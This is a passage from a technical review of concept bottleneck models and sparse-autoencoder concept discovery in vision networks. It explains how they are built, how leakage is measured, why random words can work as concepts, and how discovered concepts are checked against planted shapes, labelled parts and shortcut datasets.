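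3. **Name.** The multimodal language model GPT-4.1 sees ten images that activate an entry strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the inactive images closely resemble the active ones, so a good name has to capture the difference. The prompt forbids category names. Merging near-identical names leaves 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.
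4. **Label.** For each concept, the researchers select up to 500 images that activate the entry strongly and an equal number that don't, spread across the categories. GPT-4.1 sees them in grids of 25, along with the name and 25 reference images, and marks the concept as present or absent in each.
5. **Train the concept layer.** A single linear layer learns to predict these labels from the backbone's activations. It ignores unlabelled images rather than treating the concept as absent.
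6. **Train the classifier.** With the concept layer fixed, a sparse linear classifier learns the categories from the concept scores.

The SAE already produces a score for every entry, and the earlier DN-CBM, introduced in *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), used those scores directly. De Santis and colleagues add steps 4 and 5 because they regard a name as only a hypothesis about what an entry responds to. If an entry called "orange beak" also responds to orange feet, anyone who trusts the name will misread its score. A layer trained on images that GPT-4.1 has labelled for orange beaks should fit the name better, but it may match what the network represents less closely.

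One of their own experiments suggests that the name influences the labels more than the reference images do. On bird photographs with human labels, they replaced 5 of the 25 reference images with pictures showing a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the concept as present in 23.2% of test pictures with that other attribute, compared with 19.8% of other pictures without the concept. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.157). The researchers see this as a strength because a few bad reference images do little harm, but it may also mean that good reference images do little to correct a bad name.

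Labelling costs about $0.14 per concept and naming $0.02, for a total of roughly $45 for the birds and $425 for ImageNet. GPT-4.1's labels matched the human ones 69.5% of the time with grids of images and 74.0% with one image at a time, although the human labels are noisy too. Labelling ImageNet one image at a time would have cost $9,250 instead of $370.

### Counting the concepts in an explanation

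To compare bottlenecks fairly, researchers need to hold the length of the explanations constant. De Santis and colleagues do this with the number of contributing concepts (NCC). A concept's contribution to a category is the absolute value of its score times its weight. For one image and one category, rank the contributions u from largest to smallest and find the smallest κ for which

$$\sum_{s=1}^{\kappa} u_{(s)} \ \ge\ 0.95 \sum_{k} u_k$$

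If the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, they total 10, and 95% of that is 9.5. The first three total 9 and the first four total 9.5, so κ is 4. The NCC is the average of κ over all images and categories, including categories the model doesn't predict, so an NCC of 5 doesn't guarantee that five concepts are enough to explain the predicted category.

NCC generalises a measure from *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024), the average number of non-zero weights per category. Under that measure, a model with seven types of skin lesion and an average of five weights each can use at most 35 concepts. Under NCC, a category can draw on many concepts as long as each image needs only a few, which is useful for a category such as "pineapple" that covers both growing plants and peeled fruit. On skin lesions, M-CBM used 47 concepts and reached 72.75% accuracy with an NCC of 5, compared with 29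 concepts and 69.38% under the older measure.

### Accuracy with short explanations

De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with three other bottlenecks. LF-CBM takes its concepts from a language model and uses CLIP to learn them. VLG-CBM, by Srivastava and colleagues, also starts from a language model's list but labels the images with an object detector. The comparison uses a modified VLG-CBM, for a reason that the random-word experiment below makes clear. These are the accuracies at an NCC of 5:

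| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.12% | 64.55% | too slow to run |
| LF-CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP transformer | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.21% | 35.38% | 46.71% |

M-CBM comes closest to the original network on all three datasets, though it still loses a substantial 6.6 points on skin lesions. Its lead also shrinks when longer explanations are allowed. On birds, its advantage over LF-CBM falls from nearly 16 points to about three when accuracy is averaged over NCC levels from 5 to 30 (74.18% versus 71.09%).

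The comparison with DN-CBM is less fair on birds and skin lesions, where the other models use backbones trained for the task and DN-CBM uses CLIP. On ImageNet, the backbone doesn't explain DN-CBM's weaker result, because DN-CBM reached 79.5% with the same CLIP transformer in its own paper, evidently by adding up many small contributions.

M-CBM's explanation for a photograph of a great grey shrike is easy to follow. "Black mask across eyes" contributed 4.64 points, and the grey body and white wingbars contributed most of the rest. The modified VLG-CBM also identified the bird correctly, but its explanation included the absence of red shoulders and of a "large black spider". Explanations can also help correct mistakes. In one photograph of a skin lesion, M-CBM wrongly detected blue-grey nests and predicted basal cell carcinoma. Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction.

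De Santis and colleagues also checked whether the concept layer had learned its concepts. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that an image with a concept gets a higher score than an image without it, so guessing gives 50%. M-CBM averaged 90.0% on birds, 80.6% on skin lesions and 88.9% on ImageNet. The modified VLG-CBM averaged 62.0% on birds and 73.4% on skin lesions, but it was tested on its own concepts, some of which were impossible to see, such as "warm to the touch". M-CBM's labels come from GPT-4.1, so these scores mostly measure how well a linear layer can reproduce GPT-4.1's labels. The images were also relatively clear cases, since they activated the SAE entry either strongly or not at all.

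M-CBM also depends heavily on outside models. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model, and changed the model that decides which names to merge, accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.18% to 56.76% on ImageNet and from 73.70% to 71.40% on birds. InternVL3.5 gave more generic names, so more of them merged, and the number of ImageNet concepts fell from 2,648 to 1,768. Both versions used the same network and autoencoder, so the loss of concepts came from the naming and merging.

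### Why random words work as concepts

High accuracy doesn't show that a bottleneck's concepts mean anything. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) described bird photographs by their CLIP similarity to a list of phrases, then trained a linear classifier on the similarities. With 512 phrases, random combinations of English words did as well as attributes written by GPT-3. The random combinations were still competitive at 256 phrases, but their accuracy dropped sharply at 64.

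A small example explains why. Suppose the backbone outputs two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the original classifier scores a category as 3a₁ + a₂. Now pick two arbitrary mixtures, z₁ = a₁ + a₂ and z₂ = a₁ − a₂, and call them "pizza" and "umbrella". A new classifier can recover the original score exactly:

$$2z_1 + z_2 = 2(a_1 + a_2) + (a_1 - a_2) = 3a_1 + a_2$$

The explanation would then credit the category to pizza and umbrella. Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version for k random concepts and d activations. The expected squared error in reproducing a linear score with weights w is at most

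$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d$$

and zero once k reaches d. Here λ_max is the variance of the activations in the direction where they vary most. CLIP's vectors in the bird experiment had 512 numbers, so 512 random phrases were enough to preserve nearly everything. M-CBM's 2,648 ImageNet concepts also outnumber the backbone's 2,048 activations. If its classifier could use all of them freely, it could match the original network whatever the concepts meant.

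Sparsity usually prevents a category from rebuilding its original score out of random mixtures, because the category can use only five of them. De Santis and colleagues tested how well this limit works by replacing every concept name for the bird photographs with a random one, such as "bird pizza", before labelling.

The original VLG-CBM nearly matched the ordinary network's accuracy with an NCC of only 1.5, whether the concept names were real or random. It assigns each concept to particular species and checks for that concept only in images of those species. If "bird pizza" is assigned to the cardinal, the detector can mark it as present only in cardinals, so the concept layer learns to recognise cardinals. The modified version checks for every concept in every image. Its accuracy was substantially lower with both kinds of name, and real names did slightly better than random ones when explanations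 were short.

M-CBM clearly performed better with real concept names than with random ones at an NCC of 3 to 5, but its accuracy was similar with both from about 10 upward. The gap at low NCC is better evidence that the concepts matter than the accuracy figures alone. Even there, random names did far better than guessing, and the researchers acknowledge that limiting the NCC does not eliminate leakage.

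### Measuring leakage

Leakage can occur even when every concept label is correct. If two of four species have black wings, for example, a correct yes-or-no label narrows the species down to two. But a network might score "black wings" at 0.9 and 0.8 for the two black-winged species and at 0.2 and 0.1 for the others. A cut-off of 0.5 then labels all four correctly, but the exact score identifies the species.

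Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with the concepts-task leakage score:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

H(y) is the uncertainty about the category y, and I is how much of that uncertainty a concept removes. The learned score is ĉᵢ and the true label is cᵢ. In the example, H(y) is 2 bits. The true label removes 1 bit and the learned score removes 2, so the leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A second score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more information the learned concepts contain about one another than the true labels do.

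To validate the scores, Parisini and colleagues compared them with how well each classifier performed when given the true concept values instead of the predicted ones. If a classifier relies only on what the concepts mean, this substitution should improve its performance or leave it unchanged. In one pair of models, trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, both predicted every concept and category correctly. Given the true concept values, one still performed as well as a classifier trained on them, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Across models trained on the bird photographs, this shortfall had a correlation of 0.72 with concepts-task leakage and 0.67 with interconcept leakage, compared with 0.44 for an older measure. On skin lesions, the correlations with the two leakage scores were weaker, at 0.49 and 0.41.

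Leakage also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed some of the concepts needed for the task, because the remaining concepts encoded the missing information. Those models learned their concepts and categories together. M-CBM trains its concept layer first, so the classifier can't alter the concepts, but it can still use any extra information in the concept scores.

Both scores require true labels, so neither works directly for discovered concepts. Parisini and colleagues suggest testing such bottlenecks on datasets where people have labelled the concepts. M-CBM would then have to use those concepts, such as the 112 bird attributes, so the test would evaluate its training method but not the concepts it discovers.

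### Using the extracted scores directly

DN-CBM and the selective bottleneck in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) avoid the labelling step. Both compute their scores directly from the extracted directions, so a poor name doesn't affect the prediction, though it can mislead the reader.

DN-CBM learns its dictionary from a general collection of web images and reuses it for every task. Rao and colleagues tested whether people could correct its mistakes on Waterbirds, a dataset in which every training photograph shows a land bird on land or a water bird on water. The test photographs break this pattern. With five concepts per class, the researchers kept only those that described birds and removed the rest:

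| Test photographs | Before | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Land birds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Water birds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Water birds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |

The edit made the model much less dependent on the background, so the concept names were accurate enough to be useful. But the model's accuracy on water birds was still 20 points lower on land than on water, even though every remaining concept was supposed to be about birds. Some of the bird scores probably still carried information about the background, which would be leakage.

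Schrodi and colleagues take their directions from CRAFT's matrix factorisation and score each one by its cosine similarity to the image's activations. They noticed that a sparse classifier can still produce very long explanations, because each category may use only a few concepts but different categories use different ones. For an average ImageNet image, about 4,238 of LF-CBM's concepts affected the score of at least one category.

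Their solution subtracts a learned threshold from each similarity, keeps the largest k results and sets the others to zero. On ImageNet, this left 42 of 3,000 concepts active per image. This count includes every concept that affects any category, so it isn't comparable with an NCC of 5. Accuracy was 79.32% on ImageNet, compared with 80.9% for the original network, and 74.96% on birds, compared with 76.7%. When the researchers used random directions instead, accuracy was high with many active concepts but dropped quickly as k fell. Accuracy stayed high with the discovered directions, which suggests that these directions do more than pass the activations along.

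The researchers also checked a few concepts by editing pictures. Removing the blade from a photograph of a saw reduced the similarity of the "saw blade" concept from about 0.5 to 0.25. The concepts have no names, only example images. GPT-4o's descriptions of abstract concepts were often poor, so the researchers had to correct some and write others themselves.

### Rebuilding an image from phrases

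In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) use an SAE only to suggest concepts. Their method, PCBM-ReD, works on CLIP. A multimodal language model describes the images that most activate each dictionary entry, and another language model turns the descriptions into short phrases and scores them. The researchers discard phrases that describe something hard to see, don't help tell categories apart, or refer to shortcuts such as the background. An algorithm then picks the remaining phrases whose CLIP text vectors best rebuild the image vectors.

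For a new image, the method finds a few phrases whose text vectors c_j, with strengths w_j, add up to roughly the image's vector. It discards whatever is left over and passes the rebuilt vector to a linear classifier. If v holds a category's weights and b is its offset, the score is

$$v \cdot \sum_j w_j c_j + b = \sum_j w_j \,(v \cdot c_j) + b$$

so each phrase makes a separate contribution. If "yellow beak" has a strength of 3 and v · c_j is 0.5, it adds 1.5 points.

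The method averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on CLIP's original vectors. Without any training on the task, the rebuilt vectors scored 69.73% and the originals 69.69%. The method therefore loses almost no accuracy, but you would also expect this if the phrases were simply a good coordinate system for CLIP's space, as random words can be. Phrases from a different image encoder gave lower accuracy, which is some evidence that the choice of concepts matters.

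The filter makes it harder to know what CLIP relies on. If CLIP recognises cows partly by the field they stand in, the filter will remove "field" because it is a shortcut. The background may still influence the prediction through other phrases, but the explanation won't include it. In a study with 39 volunteers, the filter improved ratings of the explanations. This is unsurprising, because one question was whether the concepts had a clear causal link to the category, and the filter removes those that don't.

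### Which model the explanation describes

M-CBM's explanations describe its own predictions, which may differ from those of the original network. De Santis and colleagues present M-CBM as an interpretable approximation of that network, and the two share a backbone. But M-CBM's concept layer is trained on GPT-4.1's labels and its classifier on the correct categories, so neither is trained to reproduce the original network's answers. If the original network misclassifies huskies as wolves whenever there is snow, nothing in M-CBM's training specifically leads it to repeat the mistake. XNN and VisCoIN are better designed for explaining the original network because they learn from its outputs.

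The two models' accuracies on birds show only that they agree on at least half of the photographs. M-CBM's concept layer and classifier are both linear, so together they are equivalent to one set of weights per category on the backbone's activations, as in the original network's final layer. Researchers could therefore compare the models more closely by comparing these weights with the original network's. They could also check how closely each concept score follows the SAE entry it came from, to see how much the labelling changed it.

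Even a perfect match between the weights would not validate the concepts, since meaningless ones such as "pizza" and "umbrella" reproduced the original score exactly. When the concepts are meaningful, the bottleneck still does not explain how their scores are computed from pixels. The score for "black mask across eyes" could depend on another feature that shrikes share.

As with BotCL, the objection matters less to someone who plans to deploy M-CBM itself. An auditor of the original network should treat M-CBM's concepts as hypotheses to test on that network.

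### When human concepts and the network's conflict

Translating a network's concepts into human words assumes that the two are compatible. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study one way they may not be. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes positions by their distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But a diver who goes straight down gets closer to both, which seems contradictory without the concept of depth.

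Two human concepts and one dictionary entry from an SAE are frustrated if the product of their three pairwise similarities is negative. For example, if the human concepts have a similarity of 0.4 to each other, and the entry has similarities of 0.8 to one and −0.5 to the other, the entry relates in opposite ways to two supposedly compatible concepts. The strength of the conflict is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The similarities give more weight to directions that affect a small classifier's answer on images it is unsure about, because two directions can be close together without either mattering to the task.

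Parisini and colleagues also derive how a hidden concept affects the best possible accuracy of a bottleneck. In a simple case with one known and one hidden concept that matter equally, and suitable scaling, the formula becomes

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\lvert 1 + r\rvert$$

where r is the covariance between the two. If they are unrelated, accuracy is 75%. If r is 0.5, the known concept partly stands in for the hidden one and accuracy rises to 81%. If r is −0.5, the two work against each other and accuracy falls to 65%. In simulations, conflicts of this kind lowered the accuracy of bottleneck models, and they also made the known concepts harder to predict. An ordinary classifier did about equally well whether the hidden concepts conflicted with the known ones or reinforced them.

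The test on real images used CLIP to tell gulls from terns. In the photographs, "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape" tend to occur together, while "solid wing pattern" is correlated positively with the first and negatively with the second. A bottleneck trained on only the first two concepts showed more frustration between them than one trained on all three. The evidence is thin, since the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0488) and the researchers chose three concepts they already knew to conflict. The measure also uses only the dictionary entry with the strongest conflict, which might not appear in another training run.

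Still, the idea points to a risk for any bottleneck that puts discovered concepts into words. If a network groups white backs and solid wings together, GPT-4.1 may name the dictionary entry "white upperparts" and label the images accordingly. M-CBM's concept layer will then learn the birder's concept of white upperparts, and the wing pattern will either drop out of the model or leak in through another score. A strong conflict between two named concepts would be a good reason to inspect the dictionary entry responsible before settling on a name for it.

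## Tests against features known in advance

Example images can make a discovered concept look convincing even when it is wrong. A more demanding test is to compare the concepts the module finds with features that people have already identified but withheld from it. This proves less if people have established only that the features are present in the images, because the network may not use them.

### Two kinds of answer key

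Labels for the visual properties in a set of photographs can test whether a module is able to find such properties. Testing whether the module correctly describes a network also requires knowing which properties the network uses. Suppose every gull in a collection of photographs has a yellow beak and stands on sand, and people have labelled both properties. A network trained on these photographs could recognise gulls by the beak, the sand or both. If it uses only the sand, a module that reports only "sand" describes the network correctly but scores one out of two against the labels. A module that reports both properties scores two out of two but gives users a wrong description of the network.

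*UNMASK* (2026) makes the same distinction formally for text classifiers. An attribute a is correlated with a label y if

$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$$

If half of all photographs show gulls but 90% of photographs with sand do, sand is correlated with the label "gull". A trained classifier may rely on only some of the correlated attributes, and you have to examine the classifier to find out which.

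More than one set of concepts can explain high accuracy. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes an artificial dataset with 15 possible yes-or-no concepts. A bottleneck needs at least three of them, and seven different combinations classify the data accurately. Even someone who knew everything about the data couldn't tell from a perfect score which of the seven the bottleneck used.

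In *CENDRe*, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) extract concepts from convolutional networks that classify time series, such as vibration measurements from machines. They acknowledge that there is no direct ground truth for what such a network relies on. For their tests, they plant patterns in artificial data and assume that a network trained on the data relies on those patterns. This assumption is safest when the network can only get the right answer by using the planted feature. Researchers can check it by changing the feature and seeing whether the network's answer changes.

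### Images with planted shapes

Yeh and colleagues made images whose labels can be predicted only from the planted features. Each of 15 kinds of shape appears in half of the images, independently of the others, in random colours and positions. The network has to predict 15 yes-or-no labels that depend only on the first five shapes, and the other ten are distractions. One label is "shape 3 is present", and another is "exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present".

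Because the shapes occur independently, nothing else in an image indicates whether one of the five that determine the label is present. A network that gets every label right must therefore have information about all five, so the list of these shapes is nearly a list of the features the network represents. The network might still detect one arm of a cross rather than the whole cross, or represent some of the ten distractor shapes without using them.

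Yeh and colleagues used each method to extract five concepts. For each method, eight graduate students looked at the ten image patches closest to each concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. An automatic alignment score measured how accurately the best concept for each of the five shapes predicted whether that shape was in an image.

| Method | Relevant shapes recognised, out of 5 | Alignment |
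|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| k-means | 3.8 | 0.86 |
| ACE, with square patches | 3.0 | 0.74 |
| ACE, with segments | 2.8 | not measured |

Guessing would give an alignment of 0.5, since each shape is in half the images, so ACE's 0.74 is only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

The weaker methods returned the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept, or used a concept for something irrelevant. K-means had little chance of avoiding the last error because it uses only the activations and, with five clusters for fifteen shapes, cannot identify which five matter. The method of Yeh and colleagues learns concepts that help recover the network's predictions, which depend on the five relevant shapes.

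ACE does consider the output, because it ranks its clusters by TCAV score, but the labels are difficult for TCAV. For example, adding shape 2 makes the label "exactly one of shapes 2 and 3" true if shape 3 is absent and false if it is present. Each case occurs half the time, so the TCAV score could easily be close to 0.5, as it would be for an irrelevant concept. The test shows a real weakness, but it also favours the method it was designed to showcase.

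Wang and colleagues evaluated BotCL on a new version of these images, generating 18,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They counted a shape as covered if it overlapped the area where a concept's attention exceeded 0.9. Completeness measures how well the matching concept covers each relevant shape, and purity measures whether a concept covers only one shape.

| Concepts | Method | Completeness | Purity | Accuracy |
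|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ACE | 0.662 | 0.274 | – |
| 5 | k-means | 0.630 | 0.724 | 65.2% |
| 5 | BotCL | 0.618 | 0.453 | 83.5% |
| 15 | ACE | 0.614 | 0.221 | – |
| 15 | k-means | 0.816 | 0.978 | 74.7% |
| 15 | BotCL | 0.925 | 0.744 | 99.8% |

With 15 concepts, BotCL nearly matches an ordinary ResNet-18, which reached 99.9%. But when it has exactly as many concepts as there are relevant shapes, it covers those shapes slightly less well than ACE or k-means.

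BotCL's low purity may come partly from its classifier, which only adds up weighted concept scores. No weighted sum of "shape 2" and "shape 3" is high when exactly one is present and low when both or neither are. To predict that label, BotCL needs a concept that responds to a combination of shapes. The k-means results fit this explanation, because k-means finds almost perfectly pure concepts but has poor accuracy. Concepts that don't match the planted features one to one can therefore help a bottleneck predict labels.

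Newer artificial datasets help researchers check rules and diagnose failures, as well as test whether a module finds the right parts. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses 16 abstract patterns and three classes, with two rules per class. Each rule has two either-or conditions and four patterns that must be absent, so researchers can check whether an explanation gives the right rule as well as the right patterns. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset generator for testing bottleneck models, because very few real datasets have concept labels. Users can vary the choice of concepts or the quality of the labels to help work out whether a failure comes from the model's design or the data.

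Holzapfel and colleagues also report two separate scores. Representation correctness measures whether the concepts match the planted patterns, and importance correctness measures whether the patterns that determine the class get the highest importance. Their method did about as well as earlier ones on representation correctness and better on importance correctness. A module can find every pattern and still give the wrong ones the highest importance.

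### Controlled rediscovery

Artificial shapes are much simpler than photographs, so Beattie and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on photographs that already had labels, and withheld the labels until training was over. They call this method controlled rediscovery.

They trained SAEs with 16,384 entries on 100 million patch vectors from the last layer of DINOv3, using ImageNet photographs. For the test, they switched to ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have labelled every region as "person", "road", "toilet" and so on, with 151 classes in all. They then fitted a probe for every combination of entry and class:

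$$p = \sigma(wz + b)$$

Here z is the entry's activation on a patch, and p is the predicted probability that the patch belongs to the class. Only the best entry for each class is kept. Because a probe uses only one entry, it can't predict "toilet" by combining entries that each capture part of the concept. Beattie and colleagues consider this restriction appropriate because people browsing a dictionary look at one entry at a time.

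They report four measures:

- Probe R is 1 − L/L₀, where L is the probe's loss and L₀ is the loss of a probe that ignores the entry and always predicts the class's overall frequency. Losses of 0.06 and 0.10 would give 0.4.
- Average precision ranks the patches by the probe's score and averages the precision at each correct one. If a class has two patches and they come first and fourth, it is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.
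- Purity is the share of an entry's 16 most strongly activating patches that have the same label. If 12 of the 16 show heads, it is 0.75.
- Coverage is the share of classes for which some entry has an average precision of at least 0.3.

| Method | Probe R | Mean average precision | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 0.259 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 7.9% |
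| Semi-NMF | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 7.9% |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.479 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 57.6% |

Semi-NMF is a version of NMF that allows negative numbers in the concept directions. PCA covered about 12 of the 151 classes, the ordinary SAE covered 40, and the best SAE covered 87. The best k-means cluster for "person" was active on roads, while the SAE's entry marked whole people.

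K-means has higher purity than the ordinary SAE but almost no coverage, because it divides the patches among 16,384 clusters. If the clusters were equally large and a class made up 1% of all patches, one cluster could contain at most 0.6% of that class. Even a cluster whose patches all showed people would miss nearly all the other patches that show people. Purity is therefore not enough without a measure of how much of the class an entry finds.

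Accurate reconstruction didn't predict these results. When Beattie and colleagues replaced DINOv3 with Perception Encoder, a model trained on images and text, the SAE left 12% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% for the best SAE on DINOv3. But coverage fell from 57.6% to 9.2%. Within DINOv3, later layers were harder to reconstruct but produced entries that matched the labels better.

This is good evidence that SAEs can extract familiar categories without being given them in advance. But ADE20K's labels describe the images, so the results don't show which of these categories DINOv3 uses.

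### Fish and butterflies

Beattie and colleagues then tested whether the same approach could help biologists. They trained an SAE on 56,300 photographs of fish and compared its entries with labels for ten body parts on 4,600 other photographs. Seven of the ten parts had a matching entry, and the mean average precision over all ten was 0.543. Parts that filled more patches matched better, and rare parts were much harder to find. This suggests that the method may struggle to find a small watermark that appears in only a few photographs.

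The butterfly experiment starts from a question instead of a list of labels. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are species whose local forms have evolved to look almost identical. To find out what still distinguishes them, the researchers took each entry's highest activation in every photograph and calculated its selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

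There are n₁ photographs of one butterfly and n₂ of the other. U is the number of pairs, with one photograph of each butterfly, in which the photograph of the first has the higher activation. With four photographs of each, there are 16 pairs. If U is 14, selectivity is 2 × (14/16 − 0.5) = 0.75.

A co-author who specialises in these butterflies examined the five most selective entries for each of three pairs of lookalikes. Between 60% and 100% of these entries matched traits that biologists already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch on the forewing, and the top entry did so for all three pairs. One entry also exposed a labelling error, because the butterfly labelled *melpomene* that activated it most strongly was an *erato*.

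The expert judged only 15 entries, with no randomly chosen entries for comparison. The result also depended partly on the subspecies labels, which determined the ranking. Still, the SAE was given no information about fringes or red patches, and the shortlist was short enough for an expert to check in full. Beattie and colleagues describe this as rediscovery and leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

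### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Known features can also come from earlier study of the network itself. Cammarata and colleagues documented InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand in 2020 and 2021, partly by testing the neurons on artificial curves of many angles and sizes. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton used the same kind of curves to test SAE entries from the layer containing those detectors.

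Some entries closely matched the known neurons, which is reassuring because this key describes units that exist in the network. But the key can't confirm the additional detectors that filled the gaps between those neurons. Suppose one neuron responds most strongly to curves at 0° and its neighbour to curves at 40°. Both respond somewhat to a curve at 20°, so a direction halfway between them could respond most strongly to that curve. An SAE might return this direction even if no later neuron uses it.

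Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three entries: two that each responded to one of the curves, and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the double-curve entry weakened and the single-curve entries grew stronger. Gorton suspected that the double-curve entry was a failure of the SAE. This is plausible, but the result also shows that the apparent number of curve detectors depends partly on the sparsity penalty.

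InceptionV1's layers are divided into parallel branches with different filter sizes, and Gorton trained the SAE only on the branch known for curve detectors. This was another limitation, because an SAE trained on one branch can't fully recover features that span more than one. In a later SAE trained on the whole layer, even the most specialised entries had only about 80% of their weight on that branch, and many were spread across several. Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic count. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued the work on branches, but its conclusion still calls for a broader, automated survey of the network.

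### Scoring concepts against labelled parts

Few networks have neurons as well documented as these, so researchers more often compare concepts with labelled photographs. PartImageNet outlines parts such as heads and tails, and COCO-Stuff labels both objects and backgrounds such as grass and sky.

For a single image, the usual measure is overlap, as in CFM's locality score. If a concept marks 30 cells, the labelled head covers 20 and they share 15, the overlap is 15/(30 + 20 − 15), or about 0.43.

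The F1 score compares a concept with a label across many images, and combines how often the concept is right with how much it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{images with both}}{\text{images with the concept} + \text{images with the label}}$$

If a concept is active on 50 images and the label "red wing" applies to 40, with 30 images in common, F1 is 60/90, or about 0.67. Purity, measured over all 50 images, would be 30/50, or 0.6. A concept active on only three images, all with red wings, would have a purity of 1 but an F1 of 6/43, or about 0.14.

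Best-match scoring assigns each label its highest-scoring concept, and the average score depends on whether two labels can share a concept. Suppose concept A has an F1 of 0.8 with "wing" and 0.7 with "tail", while concept B has 0.6 and 0.1. If both labels can use A, the average is 0.75. If each label needs its own concept, the best pairing is B for "wing" and A for "tail", with an average of 0.65. Requiring separate concepts prevents a single vague concept from counting as a match for several parts.

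De Santis and colleagues matched LCBM's concepts one-to-one with human labels. On birds, LCBM had an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for LF-CBM, which didn't have to discover its concepts. On skin lesions, both scored 0.58.

A high score still doesn't prove that a concept responds to the thing in its label. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows this with linear classifiers, which often detect a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that accompany it. A concept that responds to water could match the label "boat" quite well if most of the boats in the test photographs are afloat. Photographs of boats on trailers would reveal the mistake.

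### Why best-match scores favour large dictionaries

The more concepts a method offers, the better the best one is likely to be. Suppose an irrelevant entry has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a label well enough to count. If N such entries are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is

$$1 - 0.999^N$$

This is 5% for 50 entries, 23% for 256 and nearly 100% for 16,384. Real entries aren't independent, so the exact figures would differ, but they would still rise with the number of entries.

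Choosing the best entry on one set of images and scoring it on another removes the matches that were pure luck, but a large dictionary still benefits from its variety. It might have separate entries for animals, dogs, heads and dogs' heads, so one of them will probably fit whichever level of detail the labellers chose.

Dictionary size complicates the ADE20K comparison, because each class could choose from 16,384 SAE entries but only 256 PCA components. Size can't explain all the results, since k-means also had 16,384 clusters and did worst on every measure except purity. It also can't explain the large difference between the two SAEs in the table, which had the same number of entries. But the gap between SAEs and PCA probably overstates the advantage of sparsity itself. Comparing PCA with an SAE limited to 256 entries would be fairer.

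Best-match scores also depend only on the entries that best match some label. With 151 classes, at most 151 of the 16,384 entries (0.9%) can affect the score, regardless of the quality of the rest.

### Shortcuts planted in training

In the most useful tests for auditors, researchers train a network on data with a built-in shortcut, check that it has learned the shortcut, and then see whether a module finds it. The chess network with the stamped word "rook" was a small example. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) used three larger ones in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*. Their datasets paired digits with colours, birds with backgrounds (the Waterbirds photographs), and blond hair with gender in celebrity portraits. In each, the shortcut agreed with the correct answer in 95% of training images.

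The network trained on Waterbirds had learned the shortcut. It classified 82.1% of test images correctly overall, but only 45.9% for the combination of bird and background where its accuracy was lowest.

Vitry and colleagues extract concepts with NMF, as CRAFT does, and then use the network's mistakes to find the suspicious ones. For an image that the network got wrong, they calculate a step in the activations that would make the correct answer more likely. Suppose the network has called a water bird on land a land bird. If the correcting step switches on a "sea" concept, the network evidently treats sea as evidence for water birds. If it has called a land bird at sea a water bird, the step should switch "sea" off. The score for each concept is

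$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{\text{missed}} + E_{\text{false}}\right)$$

where E_missed is the share of missed water birds for which the step switches the concept on, minus the share for which it switches it off. E_false is the reverse for images wrongly labelled as water birds. Shares of 0.8 and 0.6 would give a score of 0.7. The researchers treat anything above 0.55 as a shortcut.

On Waterbirds, NMF reliably produced a concept whose typical crops were at least 85% background, and such concepts tended to get high scores. Finding a background concept is weak evidence on its own, since crops of outdoor photographs contain a lot of background whatever the network has learned. Better evidence comes from removing the flagged concepts, which raised accuracy in the worst group from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts left it at 43.7%. The network had therefore been using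 at least some of what the method flagged.

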